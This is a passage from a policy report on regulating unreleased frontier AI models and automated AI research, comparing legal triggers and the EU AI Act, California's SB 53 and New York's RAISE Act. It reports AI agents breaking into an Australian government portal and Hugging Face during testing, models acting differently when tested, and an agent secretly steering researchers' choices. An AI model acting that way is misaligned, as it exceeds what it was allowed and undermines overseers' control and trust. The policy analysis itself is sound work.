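The uncertainty is more useful for choosing between rules. If the fears turn out to be wrong, a duty to report serious incidents will have done little harm, and the reports will help show that the fears were wrong. A ban on training stronger models would have done a great deal of harm. Weak evidence of catastrophe is therefore a good objection to a ban but a poor one to a reporting duty.

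### The cost to research and defence

Most of these incidents happened while companies were testing how dangerous their models were. A law that made such tests slow or legally risky could leave everyone knowing less about the dangers. Andrea Baronchelli, a complexity scientist at City St George's, University of London, wanted companies to slow the deployment of AI agents with unsolved risks while continuing the research needed to understand those risks (Science Media Centre, *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*).

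Defenders also need good models. Hugging Face used open-source models to reconstruct the attack on it, and Willison called the incident the strongest argument yet that unequal access to AI makes software less secure. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". If regulators kept new models inside companies for longer, defenders might wait longer for the tools they need.

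How much a rule would slow research depends on what it requires. METR recommended testing for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, along with better security and monitoring, none of which stops a company from studying a model. These measures do take time, and OpenAI said that its tighter controls in July slowed its research. But it released GPT-6 Astra in early September, after a two-week pause in training, so the delay was not severe.

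Requiring a government permit for every internal experiment would be much worse. A three-month review of every checkpoint, for example, would nearly halt research. A regulator could instead approve a company's containment and monitoring once, check them periodically, and let staff run tests under those conditions. It could also give security teams early access to a model, as Anthropic did through Project Glasswing.

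### Rivals in other countries

President Trump argued against slowing down in September, telling reporters that the United States wouldn't be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China by a lot (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). This is a serious objection. If the best Chinese open-weight model trails the best public closed model by about three months, an American rule that delayed every new model by two months would use up most of the lead. Companies not subject to such a rule might then make equally dangerous models.

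This counts heavily against a long delay that only one country imposes. It counts much less against security rules, which help preserve a lead because a rival that steals the weights catches up immediately. Reporting an intrusion to the victim takes someone a few days and gives nothing to China.

Foreign competition also doesn't make a domestic company's accidents less harmful. Australians had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests, and their government heard about the breach months later. Trump agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety in the same week as his remark. The agreement may achieve little, but it suggests that both governments want to avoid some of the same risks.

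### Rules that favour large companies

Compliance has fixed costs. Hiring fifty people to write reports and deal with inspectors would be a minor expense for a company with thousands of employees but impossible for a start-up with a hundred. Large developers could also help write the rules and then use them to keep competitors out. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have called for a slowdown, which gives critics a reason to be suspicious. Even Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher who wants independent oversight of release decisions, worried about companies "capturing regulation for their benefit".

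A law can exempt small developers by applying only to the most capable models or the biggest training runs. Few start-ups can afford to train a frontier model, so most would never come near the threshold. It is harder to protect a company just behind the leaders that is about to cross the threshold, because the new costs would arrive just as it was becoming a real competitor, which would help the incumbents. A regulator could phase in the duties or pay for some of the testing, but larger companies would probably still have some advantage.

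It could at least avoid relying on the incumbents' advice. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield, who also commented on the GPT-6.1 decision, wanted governments, rather than AI companies, to lead in setting clear rules. That is hard to do while most people with experience of frontier models work for the companies that make them.

### Liability and existing duties

Breaking into computers was illegal long before 2026, and victims can sue. Companies already have to protect personal data, and their customers and investors punish them for failures. Liability also has an advantage over detailed regulation, because a court can judge what a company did in a particular case, while a regulator has to guess in advance which precautions will matter. OpenAI also paused training twice and shelved a model without being ordered to.

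Existing law may be enough for ordinary losses that the victim knows about. But an organisation can't sue over a break-in it hasn't noticed, and even if it notices, it may not know whom to sue, as Hugging Face didn't at first. Criminal laws against hacking usually depend on what a person intended, and nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic seems to have intended these intrusions. Liability is also a weak deterrent when the damage would exceed everything the company owns. And many duties in current law begin only when a developer offers a model to the public.

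Liability and regulation can work together. A duty to tell victims promptly would have let the Australian agency secure its portal in August, and would give future victims the facts they need to bring a claim.

### Governments that abuse the power

A regulator that can inspect unreleased models will learn which company has the strongest one and what it can do. A government might use that knowledge to demand the model for surveillance or weapons, or to punish a company whose executives have criticised it. A power to block research is even more dangerous, because officials could halt one company's work and let a friendlier competitor continue. Governments also lose secrets, so inspectors who collected trade secrets or copies of the weights would give thieves another place to steal them from.

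The US government has already shown how much it can affect a single model. When it placed export controls on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic withdrew the model for a time. The concentration of power that Apollo Research feared would also be worse if an AI company and the government worked together.

Even without a regulator, a government that wants a secret model for itself can approach the company privately, and without reporting rules, legislators and courts would have less chance of finding out. The risk of abuse depends heavily on who receives the information and what they can do with it. An inspector who can examine a model's test results but can't take the weights has little to misuse. If a separate body decides whether to stop a project and must give its reasons and defend them in court, an official with a grudge would need the cooperation of several people who don't share it.

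## Defining the research and development to be regulated

A product law can apply from the day a company sells something, but a law on unreleased AI advances needs another starting point. Defining the regulated research too broadly will burden students and academics who endanger nobody, while defining it too narrowly means a company can arrange its work to avoid the law. No single test avoids both problems. A workable law would probably cover developers based on how much they spend, and apply stricter rules based on what they let their models do.

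### The standard definition of R&D

Governments already have a definition of research and development, which they use mainly for statistics. It comes from the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), a guide to measuring research from an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. R&D is "creative and systematic work undertaken in order to increase the stock of knowledge" or to find new uses for existing knowledge. It has to meet five criteria:

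- **Novel:** it aims at findings that are new to the whole industry.
- **Creative:** it rests on original ideas, not on routine changes.
- **Uncertain:** nobody can know the result, the cost or the time needed in advance.
- **Systematic:** someone plans it, budgets for it and keeps records.
- **Transferable or reproducible:** other researchers could use or repeat the results, even if they work for the same company and it keeps the results secret.

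A doctoral student who trains a small language model to test a new idea meets all five criteria, and the manual explicitly counts doctoral research as R&D. A team looking for ways to detect AI models that deceive their users also meets all five. If a law required a licence for AI R&D in this sense, both would need one.

The definition can also miss work that matters much more. The manual excludes routine software work, such as writing programs with existing tools. That could cover a company having its best internal model write the code for the next training run using known methods, although the code might still count as part of a larger research project. But a company that repeated its last training recipe with ten times the computing power could argue that it was only scaling a known process. Copying and reverse engineering don't count either, so a company that distilled a rival's model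 could say it was doing no R&D.

The manual's creativity criterion requires human input, so every R&D project needs a human researcher. If AI agents ran a project entirely by themselves, it might no longer count as R&D, even though the public would then have the most reason to worry about it.

Definitions written for AI avoid some of these problems but disagree with each other. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) includes research on safety and security as well as on capabilities. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) includes only work that makes AI systems more capable, but it counts the design and manufacture of better chips. A team studying deception can therefore be doing AI R&D under the first definition but not the second, and a chip factory under the second but not the first. The difference matters little for measuring how far AI has automated research,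 which was the purpose of both papers, but it matters a lot in regulation, where it could determine who needs a permit.

Exempting safety research would be difficult. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, so a company could describe much of its ordinary work as safety research. Exempting research on small models, or tests under approved containment, would be safer because an inspector can check model size and containment without judging anyone's motives.

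### Information that is secret from the start

US nuclear law controls information according to its subject. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, as Congress rewrote it in 1954, defines "Restricted Data" as information about designing, making or using nuclear weapons, about producing enriched uranium or plutonium, or about using those materials to generate energy. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person has never worked for the government. A patent secrecy order, by contrast, takes effect only after an official has looked at a particular invention.

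The definition is broad enough to cover private discoveries. In 2001 the US Department of Energy classified parts of a laser process for enriching uranium that Silex Systems, a private Australian company, had developed. Read literally, the definition also covers a great deal of harmless knowledge, including much of what an engineer needs to run a nuclear power station, so officials had to declassify large amounts of information before a civilian industry could grow.

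The US government could not control what people worked out about nuclear weapons from public sources. In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists without access to weapons secrets to design an atomic bomb. Within three years they had a credible design. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. As a result, no higher court decided whether the government may restrict ideas that a private citizen works out alone. The legal category at issue, "restricted data", is still part of US law.

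A similar rule for AI would make certain algorithms secret as soon as someone discovered them. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) doubted that anyone could describe such algorithms in advance. They added that a precise description might itself give valuable secrets to foreign adversaries. A secrecy rule also limits only who can learn about a discovery, so a company could obey it while using a dangerous algorithm carelessly on its own computers.

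### Lists of pathogens and lists of experiments

In 2012, after two research groups made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, the US government used two lists to define which biology research needed a special review. One list named 15 pathogens and toxins, and the other named seven kinds of experiment, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or a vaccine less effective. Research needed the review only if it involved both a listed pathogen or toxin and a listed kind of experiment. An ordinary study of anthrax didn't need this review, and neither did an attempt to make harmless yeast grow faster.

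The government then revised its approach several times:

| Year | What the policy covered | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Seven kinds of experiment on 15 listed agents | It missed dangerous work on other agents, including all coronaviruses |
| 2014 | A funding pause for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous | It also interrupted work on animal models for testing MERS treatments |
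| 2017 | Work expected to create an enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic | Reviewers had to predict the result, and only a handful of projects went through review |
| 2024 | A longer list of agents with nine kinds of outcome, plus work on possible pandemic pathogens | A new president ordered its replacement the day before it took effect |

The horsepox case shows how work could fall outside the 2012 policy. In 2018, Canadian scientists reported that they had built the horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA bought from a supplier. Horsepox wasn't on the policy's list. The policy also applied through US federal funding, and a drug company had paid for this work.

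President Trump's order of May 2025 suspended federal funding for what it called dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible. The order gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. That deadline passed in September 2025 without a new policy.

Biologists had decades of experience with their list of agents, and the government still couldn't settle on a definition in 12 years. Lawmakers should expect to revise an AI definition much more often. But combining two lists is a good idea. An AI rule could apply only when a sufficiently capable model is given a sufficiently risky task. This would exclude using a capable model to summarise documents or asking a weak model to design an experiment, neither of which is necessarily dangerous.

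### One model under five rules

Suppose a law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, the figure in a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. A company trains a model with 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the limit. It then improves the model with further training and lets it run experiments for its successor. The table compares this law with four others that use different triggers.

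| Trigger | First training run | Further training | Running experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity: any AI research | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Training compute: over 10²⁶ operations | Not covered | Covered if further training counts | No change |
| Capability: a set score on dangerous skills | Depends on the tests | May become covered | May become covered with better tools |
| Company: over $1 billion a year on AI R&D | Covered if the company spends enough | Same | Same |
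| Internal use: the developer relies on its own model | Not covered | Not covered | Covered, unless the company can call it testing |

The activity rule covers the company throughout, but it also covers the doctoral student. To apply it, a regulator would have to read project plans and judge what each team was trying to do. A company could describe research as software maintenance or product development. The rule would also need regular updates because the work changes. As AI takes over coding, for example, Chan and colleagues expect that people may spend more time checking whether experiments were designed and run correctly.

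### Training compute and measured capability

Training compute is an attractive measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins, and few organisations can afford to come near the limit. But in the example, the model exceeds the limit only if training after the first run counts. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, industry observers in 2025 put this further training at 10 to 20 percent of a model's total compute. At those rates, the company's total would be between 1.06 × 10²⁶ and 1.19 × 10²⁶ operations.

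Lawmakers would also have to decide whether to count the computing power used to generate artificial training data, and whether to count a failed run that the company restarted. If a model keeps learning while people use it, the line between training it and running it may disappear. A company has an incentive to choose whichever answer keeps it below the limit.

A compute limit also becomes less accurate over time. As computing power gets cheaper, the limit covers more ordinary models, and as methods improve, dangerous models can stay below it. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, yet it beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. This was partly because it used more computing power on each answer, which a limit on training compute doesn't count.

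The third step in the example makes this worse. If the model's experiments lead to a more efficient design, its successor might be much stronger and need only half the computing power. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether such a successor should be covered because a covered model helped to design it. A regulator would then have to work out how much of the discovery came from that model, from other models and from people.

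A capability rule is based on something more closely tied to the danger. A regulator could test whether a model can break into computers or carry out AI research, and cover any model that scores above a certain level. The rule would apply to a small company with a dangerous model but not to a large company with a harmless one. In the example, the model might pass that level after further training, or without any change to its weights if the company gave it better tools or more time to think.

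But a company could delay coverage by testing less, so Ball and Ramakrishnan thought that such a rule would discourage developers from investigating their own models, when the public depends on developers for most of what it knows about the risks. A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Tests also become too easy as models improve. Chan and colleagues note that by early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of all Anthropic's tests of hacking ability.

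The regulator would also have to choose between a fixed threshold score and one that rises as the best models improve. Ordinary models will eventually pass a fixed threshold, so the rule will cover more and more developers. A rising threshold always covers the leading models, but it stops covering older ones even though they are as dangerous as before.

### The case for regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these questions by regulating companies. (Ball wrote the paper before joining the White House science office.) Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI R&D in the previous calendar year or plans to spend that much in the current one. They estimated in 2025 that the United States had five to ten frontier companies.

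One argument against regulating models individually is that many dangers don't come from any one model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Two of its models might also be dangerous only in combination. One could be a highly capable agent with no knowledge of how to make pathogens, and the other a weaker model that has this knowledge. Both could pass if regulators examined each model separately.

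Proponents of regulating whole AI companies compare them to banks. US regulators supervise a bank as a whole because bad management can suddenly make its products dangerous. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. An AI model in daily use is more like a bank's product, since its safety depends on continuing supervision, security and updates. Companies and their budgets also change more slowly than models do, so a rule based on a company's spending should need fewer revisions than one based on a model's technical features.

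A company might try to get around the rule by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Courts and bank regulators already have ways of treating firms under common control as one, and with so few companies involved, an attempt would be easy to spot. Accounting is a harder problem, because the rule still needs a definition of AI R&D to decide which spending counts. A company that spends $1.1 billion could get below the limit by reclassifying $110 million of computing costs as customer service, but no plausible reclassification would get a company that spends $20 billion below it. The vagueness of "R&D" therefore matters much less here than under the activity rule, where the definition determines whether each project is covered.

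A spending rule works less well for companies behind the frontier. A developer that spends far less than $1 billion might still build a model that could help an amateur make a pathogen. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that they have no very good answer to this. A rule that applies to whole companies also covers everything a big developer does, so it doesn't by itself distinguish harmless experiments from those that need special care.

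### Internal use as the starting point

An internal-use rule applies once a developer starts using its own model. A regulator would look at who can use the model, which systems the model can access and how much work it does. The rule could cover a company that uses an unreleased model to trade shares or to do AI research. It doesn't depend on how the company trained the model, so new training methods shouldn't make it obsolete.

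It is hard to decide when testing a model ends and using it begins. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that a model can go from an experiment to something staff rely on every day without any clear moment of deployment. A single task can also be both testing and use. When a model runs experiments for its successor, it does useful work while the company learns how good the model is. A company could therefore call the work testing for months. The California and New York laws refer to using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word.

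A rule based on permissions would be clearer. It could apply when a company first lets a model, without a person's approval, start training runs, change the code that other models depend on, or use more than a set amount of computing power. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies keep lists of what their AI systems may do without approval, and a regulator could use the same lists. In the example, the rule would take effect the day the company let its model start experiments by itself. The company could still avoid the rule by requiring approval for every experiment, but then a person would at least see each one.

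Combining this with the spending rule would cover most of the important cases. Large developers would always have basic duties, and stricter ones when a capable model received one of the listed permissions. The doctoral student would have neither set of duties. A small company with a dangerous model would still not be covered, so lawmakers would probably need to add a capability test to cover it.

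### When a checkpoint becomes a new model

Developers save many checkpoints, and they make new models by retraining or combining old ones. If every checkpoint counted as a new model, a company might have to file reports every day. If only models trained from scratch counted, the company could improve one model for years without another review.

Kwon and Casper describe a model that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day in February. Each change is minor, but by March the model may be able to do much more. Current rules largely let companies decide which changes are big enough to report. One assessed model can also become several, as different teams adapt it for different jobs.

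Part of the solution is to compare each checkpoint with the last assessed version rather than the previous checkpoint. Suppose a rule requires a new assessment after a gain of 2 points on a capability index, and a company makes 20 updates that each add half a point. If the company compares each update with the previous one, it never has to reassess the model, even though the total gain is 10 points, twice Brinton's estimate of Anthropic's average internal lead. Comparing each update with the last assessed version would require a reassessment after every fourth update.

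Changes outside the weights should count too. The same checkpoint may become more dangerous if the company gives it internet access or more computing power per task, or connects it to other agents. A rule could require a new assessment after any major increase of this kind, whatever the company calls the model.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach would avoid the need to set a starting date for each model. A covered company would report at regular intervals on any major new abilities it had found in its models. Between reports, it would disclose any decision likely to produce a large gain in capability or a serious new risk. This works well for reporting, but a rule that makes a company wait before using a new model needs a date from which to count the wait.

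### How much of the work AI must do

Some proposals would apply only to automated AI research, so they need to specify how much of the work AI must do for the rules to apply. Epoch AI has published a six-level scale, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the fourth level, "AI collaborates", AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At the fifth, "AI leads", it does most of the task from a general request, while people supervise and approve the result.

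*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's self-reported figures on this scale. AI at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the company's AI R&D. It led 26 percent in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. It worked with full autonomy on none of the kinds of work that Anthropic measured. Anthropic's research could therefore count as almost entirely automated, about a quarter automated, or not automated at all under a legal definition, depending on the level of automation it specified.

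Simpler measures have already stopped being useful. According to The Decoder, Claude wrote a few percent of the code going into Anthropic's products before February 2025 and more than 80 percent by the second quarter of 2026. That share can't rise much further, even if AI takes over much more of the research. Code volume can keep growing, but Anthropic acknowledged that the eightfold rise in code per engineer almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

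An average can also hide the most important cases. If AI leads every task in two of a company's 50 equally sized research projects and none in the others, the average is only 4 percent. Yet in those two projects, AI may already be improving AI with little human involvement. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to identify every line of research in which AI leads all the tasks.

A law could instead apply once AI speeds up research by a certain amount. Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, with internal AI probably contributing. A law with a threshold of twice the earlier speed might or might not have applied,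 depending on whether it measured how fast research was done or how fast the models improved.

Nobody can observe how fast the research would have gone without AI, so any estimate of how much AI sped it up depends on a model, and the estimates differ widely. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall progress would take roughly ten times the fourfold productivity gain its staff had reported with Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that making staff about five times as fast would be enough. A company that could choose its own method of converting productivity gains into an estimate of overall progress would have a lot of control over when the law applied to it.

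Requiring a person to approve the work doesn't solve the problem either, because a company could have someone sign off on every decision while AI made most of the choices. Pistillo and colleagues describe a trial by Anthropic researchers in which, 86 percent of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent had secretly been told to favour.

It would be a mistake to delay stricter oversight until AI research is fully automated, a condition that Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* includes in its definition of recursive self-improvement. Toner and colleagues expect that there may be little evidence of AI setting research strategy until shortly before full automation. AI is likely to run experiments from start to finish well before it sets strategy, and a regulator can check whether a company has allowed it to run them. This makes running whole experiments a better trigger for stricter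 oversight than any percentage of research work automated.

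## How current laws treat unreleased models

California and New York have passed laws that explicitly cover a developer's internal use of its own models. The European Union's AI Act may cover it too, depending on how regulators and judges read a few phrases. US federal policy relies on voluntary arrangements, which mostly concern models that are about to reach customers. None of these laws requires a company to get government permission before its staff use a new model.

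To compare these laws, suppose an American company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and has no plans to sell it. Staff in San Francisco and Dublin use it as a research agent, and nobody outside the company has access.

### Models and systems in the EU AI Act

The AI Act became law in August 2024, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect a year later. The Act treats models and AI systems differently. A model becomes part of a system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface.

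The European Union's AI Act applies to an AI system if the developer places it on the EU market or puts it into service there. It applies to a general-purpose model only if the developer places it on the market. "Placing on the market" means making something available in the EU for the first time by supplying it, free or for payment, for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for its first use, either to a customer or for the developer's "own use in the Union".

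In the example, the company has put a system into service for its own use in Dublin, which alone brings few duties. The strictest rules for systems concern high-risk uses such as policing, education and hiring, and lawmakers have postponed them to December 2027 or later, according to Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm. AI research isn't among the uses the firm lists.

The rules for powerful models matter more. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk", meaning it could do serious harm across the EU. Its developer must test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The example company used 30 times as much computation as the threshold, so its duties depend mainly on whether using a model internally counts as placing it on the market.

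### Whether internal use places a model on the market

The simpler reading of the EU AI Act is that it doesn't cover unreleased models. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, interprets the Act as regulating only models on the EU market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. In ordinary language, a company that keeps a model to itself hasn't put it on any market. The legislators also wrote "putting into service" for systems but left it out for models, which suggests they meant to treat the two differently.

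In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025), Matteo Pistillo of Apollo Research argues for the opposite reading. One of his arguments is that "commercial activity" can include using a product in one's own business. He acknowledges that this stretches the usual meaning of "market" and leaves little difference between the Act's two terms.

His better argument relies on Recital 97 of the EU's AI Act. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law. Under this one, a model counts as placed on the market once the developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. A research agent needs tools, computing power and access to the company's code, so in practice it is nearly always a system. The company's use of the agent in Dublin would then bring the model under the Act.

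However, the next sentence of the recital exempts models that a company uses purely for internal processes, provided that those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The sentence after that provides that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) interprets this to mean that the exemption doesn't cover such models. On this reading, the example company would not be exempt, however private its work was. One could object that the "relevant" obligations begin only when a model reaches the market, so "always" changes nothing for a model that never does.

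A recital can help to interpret an EU law but can't override its articles. Pistillo uses this rule to reject a different recital that seems to widen the exemption for research. Opponents could use the same rule against his reliance on Recital 97, because for models, the article on the Act's scope mentions only placing on the market. The likely answer is that Recital 97 explains what "placing on the market" means and so doesn't contradict the article. Pistillo also points out that the simpler reading would oddly make the Act cover an internal system built on a weak, specialised model but not one built on the company's most capable general-purpose model.

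The European Commission's opinion has the most practical weight because only the Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) repeat the rule about a developer's own systems. They also give internal use as an example of placing a model on the market, if the use is essential to a product or affects people's rights in the EU. So the Commission would probably agree with Apollo about a model with systemic risk that staff in Europe use every day. But the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

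### The research exemptions

Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a developer places a model on the market or puts a system into service. This would probably have exempted the research prototype involved in the Hugging Face intrusion, because OpenAI was still testing it. The same conclusion holds under Apollo's reading, in which the Act applies only once internal deployment begins.

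Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a developer builds and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The example company might well describe its research agent this way. Pistillo considers the exemption narrow because a recital contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research, which the Act covers once a system is in service.

The Act doesn't define "scientific research" or "product research", so one proposal is to borrow the distinction from REACH, the EU's law on chemicals. Under REACH, scientific research means work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while scaling up a production process counts as product research. By analogy, training a small model to study deception would be scientific research, and using an agent to help use the chips that train the next model more efficiently would be product research.

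The analogy has limits, as Pistillo recognises. The Large Hadron Collider is enormous but plainly scientific. The EU's data protection law also describes scientific research broadly enough to include applied and privately funded work, so a company could cite that law instead of REACH. The company would still have to show that science was the model's only purpose during both training and use. That is hard to show for a general-purpose model whose research results go into the company's next product.

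The company may find it easier to avoid the Act by keeping the model outside the EU. If it denied its Dublin staff access to the model, the rule in Recital 97 would no longer clearly apply, because putting a system into service for one's own use requires use "in the Union". The Act also covers foreign systems whose output people use in the EU, and Pistillo suggests that this could include research results that a foreign developer shares with its European staff. But that provision covers systems, and the important duties here apply to models, so a company could probably avoid them by keeping its best internal model in the United States.

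Pistillo's memorandum and the Commission's guidelines discuss the Act as it stood in 2025. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has since amended Article 2, including its paragraph on high-risk products.

### Unreleased versions of a released model

The Commission's guidelines make some unreleased models much easier to regulate. They treat everything a developer does after a large pre-training run (the first and usually longest stage of training), including further training and merging weights, as part of the same model's lifecycle. If a developer has already put a model on the EU market, a later version for internal use counts as the same model, and the developer must keep assessing its risks.

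This argument could apply to GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved in September. If it came from the same pre-training run as GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI sells GPT-6 Astra in the EU, the Act's duties would extend to the shelved version. The argument doesn't cover a model from a new pre-training run, like the one in the example.

A company that intends to sell a new model in the EU must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that training the model will take more than 10²⁵ operations. It can learn this before training starts, because developers have to reserve computing power in advance. But the Commission's *General FAQ* describes the notification duty as covering models "to be placed on the EU market". A company could therefore argue that it does not have to report a model it plans to keep to itself, and then decide to sell it a year later.

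### What the Code of Practice adds

The Code of Practice is a voluntary document that independent experts prepared in 2025. Developers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. It deals with internal use more directly than the Act does, and its list of sources of systemic risk includes the ability to automate AI research.

Companies that sign the Code agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, and to continue developing or using a model only if they judge the risks acceptable. They also agree to send the Commission a Model Report, which must describe how they use the model to develop or test other models, and how they plan to improve the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. The report would tell the Commission a good deal about automated research.

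But as Kwon and Casper point out, developers don't have to send a Model Report until they place the model on the market. For a model that never reaches the market, the Commission mainly receives the company's general safety framework and any reports of serious incidents. The dispute over Recital 97 therefore affects what the regulator can learn as well as what the company must do. Each company also decides which levels of risk it will accept, so it could set a looser standard for models that only its employees use.

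Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions and use its formal powers if the discussions fail, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. A scientific panel can also alert the Commission to a dangerous model below the computing threshold, but the panel would first have to know that the model exists.

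### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It applies to any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later training. Most duties concerning internal use fall on "large" developers, which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. If the example company earns that much, the law covers it from the start of training, whether or not it ever releases the model.

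The law concerns catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable chance that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack by a model acting largely on its own, or a model that escapes its developer's control.

California's *SB 53* requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it assesses these risks, including the risk that a model it uses internally gets around human oversight. The developer must review its assessments when it decides to use a model extensively inside the company. It must also send summaries of its internal-use assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it proposes. The public can't obtain these summaries because the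 law exempts them from the state's public records law. The reports that developers publish when they release a model don't cover unreleased models.

Before its final changes, the law would have made risk assessments for internal models public, protected contractors who reported dangers and allowed fines of up to $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. The maximum fine is now $1 million per violation, which is 0.01 percent of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $10 billion. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be $300 million.

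Because summaries are due only every three months, the state may also learn about a new model's risks late. Anthropic's staff had a first version of Mythos from 24 February 2026. If a developer in that position had sent a summary the day before, its next one would have been due in late May, more than six weeks after Anthropic announced the model publicly. The developer would have had to assess the risks before using the model extensively, but the state wouldn't have seen the result until that next summary.

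### Incidents and whistleblowers in California

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Developers must state in the report whether the incident involved internal use.

The definition of an incident leaves out most of what went wrong in 2026. According to the Assembly's analysis, the final changes limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm. For example, a loss of control counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if it happens outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

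OpenAI's agent injured nobody when it broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal, so the company may not have had to report the breach to California. If the breach had qualified, the 15-day reporting deadline would have passed by 27 August at the latest, two weeks before OpenAI emailed the Australian agency. Even then, the law would have required OpenAI to inform only California.

Employees are another possible source of information. SB 53 protects employees who report a serious danger if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A large developer must give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company and update them every month on its investigation. An engineer who works on something else and notices a problem would have to rely on other laws for protection.

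### Putting SB 53 into practice

Under SB 53, companies write their own safety frameworks and the state can penalise them for breaking their promises, but the law doesn't set a required level of safety. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that transparency alone isn't enough, since a company could disclose a serious risk and carry on.

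*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment with Scott Singer as lead writer, takes a more favourable view. It describes the law as a way to gather evidence while AI is changing too fast for detailed rules. Companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check what the companies report. This approach depends on California having people who can do the checking.

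A year after the law passed, the study still treats some basic matters as choices for California to make, including which companies to cover, how much detail to require in a framework, and how officials should identify the serious cases among incident reports. It recommends that the state build its capacity to evaluate models, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. One of the writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' reports.

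The Assembly may need to amend its narrow definition of an incident, because more staff won't help officials investigate a break-in that no company has to report.

### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amendments that brought most of it into line with SB 53. The amended law doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027.

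The amended act has nearly the same provisions on internal use, including the published framework and the quarterly summaries. It differs from California's law in several ways:

- Large developers must register with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and must renew the registration every two years.
- They have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.
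- Repeated violations can cost up to $3 million each, after a maximum of $1 million for the first.
- The act has no protections for whistleblowers.

The act covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. The example company, with staff in San Francisco and Dublin, could fall outside it. Most large AI developers have employees or customers in New York, but a company could try to keep a particular internal model out of the state.

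### Federal orders and the September accord

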